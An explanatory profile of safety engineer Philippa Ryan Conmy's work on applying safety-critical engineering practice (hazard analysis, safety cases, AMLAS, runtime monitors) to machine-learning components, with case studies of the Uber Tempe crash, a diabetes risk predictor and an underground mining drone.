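# Philippa Ryan Conmy on applying safety-critical engineering practice to AI

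## Her background and the engineering practice she starts from

Philippa Ryan Conmy is a software safety engineer at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research group that studies how to show that autonomous and AI-enabled machines are safe enough to use. Safety engineers work in industries such as aviation, rail, nuclear power and medical devices. They call a system safety-critical if its failure can harm people or the environment, and they expect its makers to argue in writing, with evidence, that the danger it poses is acceptable. Much of her recent work examines how this practice applies to systems with a machine learning (ML) component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

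### Career and names

Her staff page, the University of York's *Dr Philippa Ryan*, lists a first degree in maths and music and a master's in computer science and artificial intelligence, both from Leeds, and a doctorate from York. In an interview for the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), she traces her interest in safety to her first job, at Leeds General Infirmary, where she worked on compressing digital mammograms. A terabyte drive filled a room at the time, so the hospital needed to save space, but the compressed image had to keep everything a doctor might need for a diagnosis. She then moved to York for her doctorate on the safety of avionics software (the software in an aircraft's electronics), focusing on operating systems, and stayed on for some years as a research associate.

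*Safe Composition of Real Time Software*, which Conmy wrote with her York colleague Bate, dealt with a mismatch that closely resembles one in her later work. Developers of critical software had begun to assemble it from modules, while most standards still assumed a monolithic design, and a module on its own gives a safety analyst little context.

She left for industry, where she worked as a software and system safety assessor and consultant on aerospace, medical devices, ships and autonomous cars. According to the University of York's *Our team*, she wrote safety cases, analysed code, acted as an independent safety adviser and contributed to standards. She also chaired a Safety Critical Systems Club working group that wrote guidance on autonomous systems. The club is a British body for people who work in system safety. Several of her publications from these years come from Adelard. According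 to Stroud's slides, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), Adelard is a London consultancy that specialises in safety cases, works on nuclear systems among others, and now belongs to NCC Group. She co-wrote its *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) for the defence sector. She has since returned to York as Lloyd's Register Foundation Senior Research Fellow, and has more than 25 years in the field.

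Finding all her papers requires searching under three surnames. She appears as Philippa Conmy on early York work, as Philippa Ryan at Adelard and on recent papers, and as Philippa Ryan Conmy on others. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) is recorded under all three, with "Ryan" on the title page, "Conmy" in the library's citation and "Ryan Conmy" in the journal reference.

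### From hazard to safety case

Autonomous machines are older than the current interest in them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), which Ryan Conmy co-signed, gives the Docklands Light Railway in London as an example and says that such systems have good safety records. Suppose engineers are designing the door control for a driverless train, using ordinary hand-written software and no AI.

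The engineers begin by looking for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in a given setting. An open train door, for example, is normal at a platform but a hazard at 60 kilometres an hour. The engineers go through each function of the door control and ask what happens if it acts late, at the wrong moment, or not at all.

For each hazard they then estimate the risk, which combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A fall from a moving train is likely to kill, so the severity is high. The likelihood depends on how often the lock or its sensor fails, how often that happens while the train is moving, and how many people lean on the doors.

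Engineers then turn the result into safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system must or must not do to keep the risk acceptable. Two examples are "the motors shall receive no power unless every door reports closed and locked" and "if a door opens in motion, the brakes shall apply within one second". Programmers can write code to meet these requirements, and testers can check whether it does. The standard for their industry sets how much review, analysis and testing they must do, and usually requires more where a failure would do more damage.

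In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a white paper that Ryan led, she, Porter and colleagues set two conditions for how far developers must reduce risk. The risk must be at least tolerable, with likelihood and severity below some threshold, and the developers must also have reduced it as far as possible in both design and operation. They can do so by finding bugs, improving the design, adding operating rules, or making an accident less severe, as a sprinkler does in a fire. British law limits this duty with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is usually read to mean that the people responsible must take a further measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. A second, independent sensor on each train door is cheap and means that no single broken sensor can mislead the train, so the engineers fit it.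 An attendant at every door would reduce the risk again, but the cost would probably be grossly out of proportion to that reduction.

The risk left after all this is the residual risk. Ryan and her co-authors hold that some always remains, and conclude that it may be unfair to blame developers for an accident if they took due care to reduce the risk.

To persuade others that the system is safe, the engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. At Adelard, Ryan Conmy and her colleagues used a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The top claim, "the door control is acceptably safe", is too vague for any test to support, so the engineers first make it precise, for instance by stating how often a train may move with a door open. They then split it into smaller claims about the sensors, the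 software and the maintenance, until each can be checked directly against a test report or an inspection record.

An independent assessor or a regulator reads the case and decides whether to accept it. Ryan and colleagues point out that lawyers may also use the document years later, in legal proceedings after an accident, to work out how the risk materialised and whose job it was to prevent it.

### The conventional standards

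Different industries have their own versions of this sequence. The ones that recur in Ryan Conmy's work are these.

| Standard or practice | Field | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aviation software | Objectives for developing and checking airborne software, stricter where a failure would have worse effects |
| ARP4754A | Aircraft and their systems | A development and safety life cycle for the whole aircraft, within which the software has its place |
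| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Treatment of hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Treatment of hazards that arise with nothing broken, because the intended function falls short in some situation |
| IEC 61508 | Industry in general | A common scheme for safety-related electronics and software, on which several industries built their own |
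| Defence Standards 00-056 and 00-055 | UK defence | Safety management and safety cases for defence systems, with further requirements for software and other programmable parts |
| Goal-based regulation | UK nuclear industry | A legal goal, with the operator left to argue how the plant meets it |

ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the problem with ML, which is that a perception system can run exactly as built, on healthy hardware, and still miss a pedestrian. In a standards survey published in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a collection that Ryan Conmy co-edited, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) noted that, unlike ISO 21448, traditional safety standards did not derive requirements from the intended function. Goal-based law may also help, since it doesn't prescribe the technical means in advance. Speakers from Britain's energy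 and nuclear regulators made that case at a symposium her centre held, according to the University of York's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025).

### Where machine learning strains the practice

Suppose the train must also stop for people on the track, using a camera and a trained image classifier. This requirement is harder to specify than the ones about doors, because nobody can write down what a person looks like in every posture, coat and light. Developers instead train the classifier on labelled examples, so the objectives "are not directly defined", as McDermid and colleagues put it.

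Researchers have looked for substitutes that a computer can check, such as pointwise robustness. For an input x, such as a photograph, a neighbourhood η contains all slightly altered versions of x. The classifier is robust at x if it gives every y in η the same label as x. In their 2019 paper, Bloomfield and colleagues object that the neighbourhoods in use are arbitrary and that no one can list in advance all the inputs x at which the property ought to hold. One could also object that a classifier can be robust at x and still be wrong, for example if it labels a person as a post in every version of the photograph. Bloomfield and colleagues also call perception algorithms notoriously difficult to specify, let alone verify, and they count that as a gap in the available methods, which need a specification to start from.

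ML's opacity makes matters worse, because conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that this is considered infeasible for ML. (Bloomfield was Ryan Conmy's co-author at Adelard.) In the 2019 study, she and her colleagues ran static analysis, which examines code without executing it, on the source code of YOLO, a widely used open-source program for recognising objects in images. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and unchecked operations that could load wrong but plausible weights, the numbers that training produces. Static analysis can find ordinary bugs like these, but it can't show whether the right weights recognise a car.

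The other study tested YOLO on a golf cart. Ryan Conmy, Gareth Fletcher and Kazuki Imai describe the tests in a note in the 2020 collection. The cart ran on rollers in a small laboratory, facing a panel with the back of a car printed on it, and was supposed to brake. In many runs YOLO classified the whole panel as a "bed", a problem that had not appeared in fully virtual simulation of the same cart. The authors thought the blank white space around the printed car was probably the cause, because YOLO had been trained on images with different surroundings. They suggested printing a road behind the car or deleting "bed" from the possible answers. Either change might well work, but neither is like tracing a faulty door signal to a wire or a line of code.

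Fences keep people off a light railway and signals keep the trains apart, so its designers can more or less list what a train will meet. By contrast, McDermid and colleagues write, cars on public roads and robots that share a factory floor with workers operate in surroundings that are complex, changing and only partly visible to the machine. Developers can't practically show that an autonomous vehicle is safe just by driving it. The golf cart note cites an estimate that this would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

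McDermid and colleagues say the most fundamental challenge of automation is that it hands decisions to a machine that lacks a person's understanding of the world. A person asked to drive from York to London makes countless decisions that nobody specified, such as when to let someone merge and how to interpret a ball rolling into the road. They call ML a secondary though very important challenge. That ordering seems logically right to me, since hand-written driving software would face the first challenge too. In her interview, Ryan Conmy warns against assuming that a human supervisor can react in time when AI fails, because it fails in unpredictable and complex ways.

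The standards do not yet account for all this. In a talk listed in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*, from November 2026, her York colleague Simon Burton argued that ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and DO-178C all depend on breaking explicit requirements into smaller ones, tracing each through design to test, and having software that behaves deterministically. Ryan and colleagues mention a catalogue of more than 400 AI standards but find little consensus on good practice for safe ML. This weakens an argument engineers normally rely on, that they followed the accepted method, so engineers have to prove more in each safety case.

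### Her position

In the University of York interview, Ryan Conmy says that adding AI to safety-critical systems "had been counter to good industrial practice", because most AI, and ML especially, is very hard to design safely and to assure. An assessor who asks for checkable requirements and understandable components would have kept ML out. She gives this difficulty as her reason for returning to research, and describes a culture clash between the slow, conservative safety field and the fast-moving AI field.

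Her years as an assessor also shaped how she judges solutions. Even low-risk systems can need a huge amount of documentation and effort, and an assessor has to pick out the issues that matter to safety. She therefore wants any method she develops to be "pragmatic, scalable" and focused on the practical problems of deployment. Even a sound technique would fail that test if a team of specialists needed a month to apply it to one component.

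In her 2024 paper with McDermid, Ryan Conmy argues that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement them, above all where ML perceives and decides. She and McDermid give the search for single points of failure as an example of a practice that still applies unchanged. The same reasoning gave the train door its second sensor. Their additions include two York methods, SACE for the autonomous system as a whole and AMLAS for its ML components, both of which end in a safety case.

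Five years earlier, the Adelard paper she co-wrote had called for "disruptive innovation" in assurance, but its position was closer to the 2024 paper's than that phrase suggests. It also kept the safety case at the centre and recommended established tools such as static analysis. It left open whether ML-based systems can practicably use the familiar remedy of surrounding a doubtful component with diverse backups so that less depends on it. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its approach, like the standards, is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

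## Hazard analysis of machines, data and human duties

The engineers who asked what happens if each of the train door's functions acts late or not at all were doing a simple guideword analysis. A guideword is a prompt such as "late", "missing" or "too much" that an analyst applies to each function in turn to find the ways it can go wrong. The best-known version, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), began in the chemical industry as a way to examine flows through a plant, and software engineers later used it on flows of data. "Too much" might mean an oversupply of one chemical in a plant, or a repeated signal to the accelerator in a car. The analyst then has to work out whether the suggested failure matters in that setting.

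Guidewords suit ML components because the analyst needs to know what a component is for but not how it works inside. Without examining a neural network, for example, an analyst can ask what would happen if it reported a pedestrian too late. In papers she led, Ryan Conmy has applied guidewords to an autonomous machine, to the data used to train an ML component, and to the duties of the people around it.

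### Autonomous machines

The 2024 paper she co-wrote with McDermid describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For example, a drone's barometer senses air pressure, and its software works out the altitude from that reading as part of the understanding step. The readings and the conclusions drawn from them form the machine's world model. The machine then decides what to do and acts, which changes its surroundings, and the cycle starts again.

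Separating the steps helps because similar accidents can have different causes. A car may hit a cyclist because its world model omitted the cyclist, or because it pulled out even though the model placed the cyclist correctly. McDermid and colleagues therefore use two analyses. In one, they apply a modified HAZOP to sensing and understanding, covering sensor limits and typical ML model errors. In the other, they look for decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model.

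Both feed into SACE, the York method for the whole system. SACE changes conventional hazard analysis in several ways. It starts by defining the operating context, the conditions in which the machine is meant to work safely. The same humanoid robot, for example, poses different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. Within that context, analysts look for hazards one scenario at a time, because the surroundings are too complex for a single list. They must then argue that they have considered enough scenarios.

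Designers using SACE also work upwards from component failures, including misclassifications and missed detections as well as the usual broken parts. They assume that the machine will sometimes leave its intended context. Handing control to a person may then be infeasible or unethical, so they have to plan how the machine will stay safe by itself.

In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues examine a case in which a pilot is flying a drone through newly blasted tunnels, which are unsafe for people, when the radio link fails. Nobody can fetch the drone, and it can't simply land because its battery could overheat and ignite methane or coal dust. It has to fly back through dust and darkness without satellite navigation.

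The team first described the operating context, including the spacing of the reflective markers on the tunnel roof. They then listed four hazards and concentrated on the drone flying into a wall or a fixed object. Their first design recorded the pilot's commands and replayed them in reverse, since the way in had been free of obstacles. Using the guideword "omission", they identified that a command might be missing from the recording. In response they required time stamps, a sanity check on the commands, and a hover whenever the drone could not determine its status.

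The old methods made it fairly easy to find the hazards and suggest remedies, but the evidence that the remedies worked was weak. The simulator did not detect collisions with the tunnel walls, and its runs were not repeatable. Ryan and colleagues concluded that simulation was useful for early design but might give only limited assurance for a mature design.

### Training data

A gap in the training data can become a hidden fault in an ML component. In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (2023), Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues looked for such faults in a tool for patients with type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient is at high or low risk of a related condition, here high blood pressure, and gives the clinician a second opinion. Wrongly predicting high risk could lead to unnecessary medication with side effects, and wrongly predicting low risk could leave the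 patient untreated and at risk of a heart attack or stroke.

The team treated the data entering the training process as the flow in a HAZOP. These are some of their results for body mass index (BMI), the measurement that most influenced the predictions, and for the make-up of the patient group.

| Guideword | What could be wrong with the data | Possible effect | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
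| No | An ethnic group is absent | The model has not learned about a group with a higher genetic risk | An expert reviews the database |
| Part of | Some records lack a BMI | Poor predictions for patients with high or low BMI | Better estimates of the missing values |
| More | Too many patients have a high BMI | Less accurate predictions for patients with a low BMI | Training samples from the whole range |
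| Early | The BMI is out of date by the time of diagnosis | The model underestimates the risk | Records from close to the diagnosis |

Developers commonly fill in missing values with estimates, a practice called imputation. Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues complain in their seminar slides, *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*, that too many papers in the area "maximise metrics without understanding risk". Imputation can raise a model's average accuracy while hiding that the model has become worse for one group of patients.

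The database held more than 42,000 rows and 14,000 kinds of clinical record, too many to analyse one by one with this method. The team cut the kinds of record to 20 and trained a first model, with imputed values, to see which mattered most. This is practical but slightly circular, because poor recording by clinics may make a measurement look unimportant. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might have revealed patterns they missed. Their clinical expert added that a gap can be informative, since a patient may have missed a test because they were ill.

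They also could not calculate the likelihood of a wrong prediction for each patient. A risk estimate usually combines severity and likelihood, and they had only severity, so they chose to reduce the risk as far as possible at every stage. Every row of the published extract includes the clinician's conversation with the patient as one of the remedies.

### Duties

If so many remedies depend on one person, a safety engineer needs to know that person's duties and what happens when others neglect theirs. The white paper on evidencing responsibility, which Ryan led, adds this to hazard analysis. Its basic formula is "Actor A is (type) responsible for Occurrence O", where an actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission.

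The formula builds on work she co-wrote with the philosopher Zoe Porter. The latest version is Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, who take four types of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- **Role responsibility** covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a driver's duty to watch the road.
- **Causal responsibility** means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The suggested test is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient to produce the outcome.
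- **Legal responsibility** means liability to punishment, compensation or another legal sanction.
- **Moral responsibility** is the type on which the papers differ, and the white paper defines it as answerability.

A person is answerable for something if others can appropriately ask them to justify it. Whether they deserve blame depends on their answer. Ryan and colleagues chose this definition of moral responsibility partly because some risk remains even after careful work and because good safety practice encourages people to report problems without fear. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, defined moral responsibility in terms of praise and blame. An AI system can be responsible only in the sense of having tasks to perform or causing an outcome because, according to Porter and her co-authors, it cannot choose to act otherwise.

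The analysis starts with an initial model, a diagram of who is supposed to do what and which outputs each actor depends on. Engineers then apply guidewords to the tasks and outputs. The 2023 version includes guidewords made for duties, such as "misassigned", "overloaded", "duplicated" and "missing". This produces an analysed model, in which a failed task becomes another type of responsibility. A driver who had the task of intervening and did so too late becomes answerable for the late intervention. If the driving system's warning was also late, the system is treated only as a cause. The finished models go into the safety case as evidence.

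The white paper uses them to look for three known problems. A responsibility gap exists when it is difficult to hold developers or manufacturers responsible for an AI system's harmful behaviour. The problem of many hands arises when so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. A liability sink is an operator who takes the blame for an AI system's outputs, which they did not create and may not understand.

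### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the collision in detail.

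The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds or so, it switched her label repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never to "pedestrian". At each change the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as stationary or assumed that she was travelling along the neighbouring lane. The system determined only 1.2 seconds before impact that she was fully in the car's path and that the car could no longer steer around her.

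Even then the car did not brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so its software waited one second before responding to any emergency and did not alert the driver during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

In the four-step cycle, discarding her track was a fault in understanding, and the one-second wait was a fault in deciding. Even with a perfect world model, the wait could have killed someone, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

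The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, and had cut the crew from two people to one. It rarely reviewed its recordings of drivers.

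In simplified form, the white paper's two models of the crash look like this.

| Actor | Task in the initial model | Finding in the analysed model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Warn of a collision | Late warning; a cause only |
| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | Insufficient monitoring and late intervention; answerable, and criminally liable for endangerment |
| Uber's test division | Analyse risks and monitor the driver's attention | Both insufficient; answerable as an institution |
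| Pedestrian | As a road user, follow the rules and watch for traffic | Crossed where there was no crosswalk; a cause |

Together, the rows show how other actors' failures increased the burden on the driver. The engineers had poor safety requirements because the risk analysis was poor, the system they built warned too late, and nobody checked whether the driver was watching. Yet only the driver was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test civil liability in court. They also find a many-hands problem inside Uber, because the public record does not trace its failures to individuals.

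Just after mentioning this crash in her University of York interview, Ryan Conmy says she doubts that a human supervisor can react in time. She concludes that engineers should design safety into the system from the start. The warning at Tempe came too late for anyone to use, but the NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to see the woman and avoid or soften the collision without any warning. The crash is therefore weak evidence that people are too slow, but much stronger evidence that a person whose only job is to watch a machine will stop watching, and that the employer should have expected this.

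Her conclusion holds on either reading, because a safeguard that depends on constant attention is a poor one. McDermid and colleagues likewise suggest that shared control may be riskier than higher levels of automation, since people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over from it.

### The diabetes predictor and the clinician

The white paper returns to the diabetes tool to test whether a responsibility model can find problems before an accident. Reaction time matters less for a clinician than it did for the Tempe driver, because the clinician has minutes rather than seconds to act. The clinician's difficulty is knowing when the tool's prediction is wrong.

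The white paper found that, among records documenting patients' backgrounds, about 20 came from less deprived patients for every one from a more deprived patient. It also gives missing-data rates of about 15% and 5%. It doesn't make clear which rate belongs to which group, but it says elsewhere that more values are missing for the more deprived patients, so the 15% is almost certainly theirs. (The 2023 data paper reports that more than half the values were typically missing for each kind of record, but it describes a different selection of the data, which may explain the difference.) The tool may therefore be wrong more often for people in deprived areas, for whom a missed heart attack is just as serious as for anyone else.

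It is hard to say whose failure this is. Many clinics built the database over many years, and one unrecorded test barely affects it. Staff kept records to treat patients, and nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI system. Ryan and her co-authors call this a responsibility gap.

To remedy this, they add a "Compensation for bias" task to the model and assign it to the AI developer, who has the skills to impute missing values. The developer is then answerable if training remains insufficient, but can justify the result by showing that the team reduced the bias as far as possible and disclosed the rest.

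This assignment is sensible, but imputation addresses only the smaller part of the problem. If 5% of values are missing from the larger group and 15% from the smaller, the ratio of recorded values is about 22 to 1, and filling every gap only brings it back to 20 to 1. Imputation estimates missing values in existing records and does not add more deprived patients to the data. Its estimates may also rely on patterns from the larger group, and the 2023 data paper warns that imputation can introduce bias.

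Any remaining bias affects the clinician. In the analysed model, a wrong prediction contributes to a wrong treatment, for which the clinician is answerable and perhaps liable in civil law. Ryan and colleagues had already noticed in the 2023 version that their own remedies made this worse. They asked the clinician to question the patient, study the tool's explanations and put clinical expertise first, which could lengthen consultations. They concluded that the tool had arguably increased the clinician's burden of risk.

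According to the white paper, a clinician who knows about the bias can question predictions for deprived patients and justify overruling them. This protects patients if someone passes on the warning in a form a busy clinician can use.

### Objections

The authors acknowledge that they had the accident report when they built the Tempe model. It is easy to label a warning "late" after learning that it came 0.2 seconds before impact. They present the diabetes study as the forward-looking test, and it did lead them to a new task. But they already knew about the data problems from their earlier work, and the failures they traced were hypothetical. They suggest returning to the diabetes model if an accident happens, to check whether it included the right issues.

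A further doubt is that largely the same team classified the same failure differently in two versions of the Tempe analysis. The 2023 version made Uber only causally responsible for the insufficient risk analysis, because its staff had worked under heavy pressure. The white paper makes Uber answerable for it and treats the pressure as part of the justification that staff might give. The second treatment seems better, since an investigator would want to hear about the pressure. But the white paper leaves for future work the criteria for deciding when a party that caused a failure is also answerable for it, and without them two assessors could easily disagree.

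Practitioners had not formally tested the method. The authors report encouraging discussions with experts and say a formal study or a trial on a real safety case would be valuable. Such testing is important because Ryan Conmy holds that methods should be pragmatic and scalable, and the diagrams could become very large for a product with dozens of suppliers. The authors accept that nobody can record every decision and propose to model only the key relationships.

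Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring have argued that responsibility gaps can be valuable, because they spare individuals unfair blame and can relieve people of the burden of making decisions. Ryan and colleagues reply that they want to reduce the gaps to protect people from unfair blame and to learn from mistakes, not to punish anyone. The Tempe crash supports them on blame, since the difficulty of holding the developers responsible did not protect the driver. Ryan and colleagues do not directly answer the point about the burden of making decisions. In the diabetes case, at least, the clinician still has to decide, and now has to weigh a second opinion.

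## Safety requirements, evidence and standards for learned components

Once engineers know how a learned component can contribute to a hazard, they have to decide how well it must perform and find evidence that it does. At York, Ryan Conmy does this with AMLAS, a method for ML components that her colleagues Hawkins, Paterson and others (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. She is not one of its six authors, but she co-wrote the safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced at Adelard for Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

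### From the road to the bounding box

One example in the AMLAS guidance is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. From 50 metres away, the object detector must identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. This requirement includes no algorithm or metric, and a human lookout could meet it. But a neural network for this task outputs labelled rectangles called bounding boxes, so the developers have to restate the requirement in terms of these boxes. In the guidance, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

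This translation can leave out much of the original requirement. If the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, it draws no box and so doesn't break the 10% rule. A box around only someone's legs would also pass. The developers therefore need other requirements. A performance requirement might specify how often the detector must find a pedestrian and how often it may report one who isn't there. A robustness requirement might specify the conditions in which that performance must hold, such as rain or low sun.

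The acceptable miss rate depends on the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving it from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. If a separate radar also detects people, the camera's acceptable miss rate would be higher. A human supervisor might raise it too, but developers have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically.

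In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Engineers normally trace each requirement to specific parts of the design and individual tests, but with a neural network they may only be able to trace it to the entire network or a broad set of training data. They also can't guarantee that the network always meets the requirement. The templates recommend defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible. This takes expertise in both risk and ML, because someone has to convert statistical measures of confidence into a tolerable level of risk.

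### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside the component's development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a road-sign detector.

The developers start with scoping, establishing what the detector does in the car and what its failures could cause. A missed stop sign could send the car into a junction at speed. Reading a sign correctly can also be dangerous if the car then obeys a sign meant for other traffic. For example, it might stop on the main carriageway of a motorway because of a sign meant only for traffic leaving it. The AMLAS argument assumes that the system engineers gave the detector the right safety requirements. The engineers have to justify those requirements in the safety case for the whole car.

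Next comes the requirements stage, where the developers make the translation described above and check the result against the original requirement.

The data stage matters because the data partly replace a written specification. In supervised learning, developers supply pairs (x, y), here an image and its correct label, and assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x). Training finds a function h that approximates f. A single frame of high-definition video contains over six million values, so nobody can list every possible x, and developers must instead argue that their examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If the data include no snow-covered signs, the specification has a gap, similar to the one in the diabetes example, where the data lacked a group of patients.

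During the learning stage, training reduces the loss, a measure of how far h is from f. A loss that counts all errors equally treats reading a 60 mph sign as 30 the same as reading a 30 mph sign as 60, though the second error is usually more dangerous. McDermid and colleagues mention shaping the loss function as one way to meet the safety requirements.

For verification, testers use data that was not used in development and choose cases that are realistic but difficult. In the deployment stage, the team checks that the earlier results still hold on the car's hardware and within the complete system.

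Developers often have to return to earlier stages. If verification shows that the detector fails at dusk, they may need to revise the robustness requirement, collect more images and train again. At the end of each stage they fill in a template argument with their results, so they build the safety case alongside the component.

McDermid and colleagues list several uses of AMLAS, including a satellite system for detecting wildfires and an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. The braking study is better evidence that others can follow the method, because none of the AMLAS developers took part. In a notice for certified military aircraft, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) also includes AMLAS in the guidance that applicants may consider. This is evidence of uptake, but showing whether the method makes systems safer would take accident records.

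### Claims and defeaters

The Adelard templates use the Claims, Arguments, Evidence format and allow five kinds of link between a claim and its support. An engineer can split a claim into parts, make it more precise, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, calculate or prove a value, or attach evidence directly. Each link needs a side claim that justifies it. For example, an engineer who splits "the camera works at all hours" into day and night has to justify leaving out dusk.

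A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters (reasons to believe the claim is false) from undercutting defeaters (reasons to doubt its support is good enough). They say all safety engineers question their own arguments but often leave the doubts implicit. The templates put the doubts into the diagram, where a reviewer can see them.

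According to the Adelard report, one plausible claim for an ML sensor is that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. If a team supported this claim with a single test report, an assessor could object that the tests covered too little and that sensors can perform worse in rain. Both doubts appear in the Adelard report.

Poor test coverage is an undercutting defeater, because the 80% may hold only on the streets tested. The team responds by adding a sub-claim that the tests match the operating context and running more tests to support it. Suppose the new tests include wet weather, and the tracker finds only 60% of pedestrians in the rain (an invented figure). The doubt about rain is now a rebutting defeater, and a better explanation of the old tests won't remove it. The team can improve the tracker and test it again, or limit the claim to dry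 weather and add a claim that the vehicle detects rain and stops safely. The second option narrows the safety case and makes it depend on a rain detector that was not in the original design.

It is harder to say how much doubt remains once a team has answered the defeaters. The report outlines a "calculus of confidence" for combining doubts but describes it as a research topic. The authors expect that in many situations people will simply judge whether a doubt is still significant. They also admit that justifying the evidence "could get horribly recursive", because the test report needs evidence that it is trustworthy, and so does that evidence.

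### Safety monitors

The report called two other performance claims plausible. One was that a traffic light detector found 95% of the lights in Vitoria with 60% confidence, and the other was that a GPS check removed 80% of false traffic light detections. These figures date from early 2021 and are a poor guide to current detectors, but they do explain the authors' choice of design, because if a tracker misses one pedestrian in five, something else has to keep the vehicle safe.

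Their design surrounds the ML sensor with three kinds of guard and adds a recovery function that acts when a guard detects trouble.

The environment guard checks whether conditions suit the sensor. A simple device can detect an obvious mismatch, such as a photocell that detects when it is too dark to fly a drone. Subtler mismatches may require a confidence measure. In one technique, developers train a network to output a confidence value c along with its prediction P. They calculate the loss on cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. A low c moves the result towards T, which reduces the loss from a bad prediction but adds a separate penalty, so the network learns to lower c mainly where it is likely to be wrong. Since c is not a probability, engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

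The health guard checks the model itself for signs of stress, such as unstable predictions. It can make slightly altered copies of an input, mainly changing the features that most affect the output, and count how many get the same label. A low count means the prediction is unstable. But an unfamiliar object may get the same wrong label every time, so the authors say this method cannot replace the environment guard.

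The behaviour guard checks the sensor's inputs and outputs against rules that should always hold. For instance, a car that was 40 metres ahead cannot be 10 metres behind a tenth of a second later.

Engineers still have to justify the monitor itself:

- They need to define an operating envelope that is both safe and useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the ML sensor.
- They have to show that the guards respond early enough for recovery to work, but not so readily that they keep interrupting normal operation.
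- They must look for common causes of failure, such as a guard and a sensor that depend on the same camera.
- They have to consider errors that stay inside the envelope, because the monitor may not detect them.

Recovery also needs its own analysis. The report suggests that a vehicle whose sensors have all failed could slow down and stop. The mining drone could not safely do the equivalent.

The guards in the example contain no ML because they require more confidence than the sensor. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with using the learned confidence measure, which comes from the same network the guard is supposed to check. The report accepts that such a measure is unlikely to be diverse enough by itself. A non-ML guard such as a photocell is easy to assure, but it won't detect an unusual pedestrian.

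Where a single monitored sensor isn't good enough, the authors suggest combining several sensors in a model of the surroundings. If five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. The report gives the same figure for precision, the share of reported objects that are real, but precision also depends on how common the objects are. Independence is difficult to establish. If developers train all five sensors on data without wheelchair users, all five may miss a person in a wheelchair.

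Such a model can also represent more than one possibility at once. If the sensor data don't show whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, the vehicle can plan for both until it gets a better view or has to brake. Uber's software at Tempe handled this much worse, discarding the woman's track each time it classified her differently.

### How much testing can show

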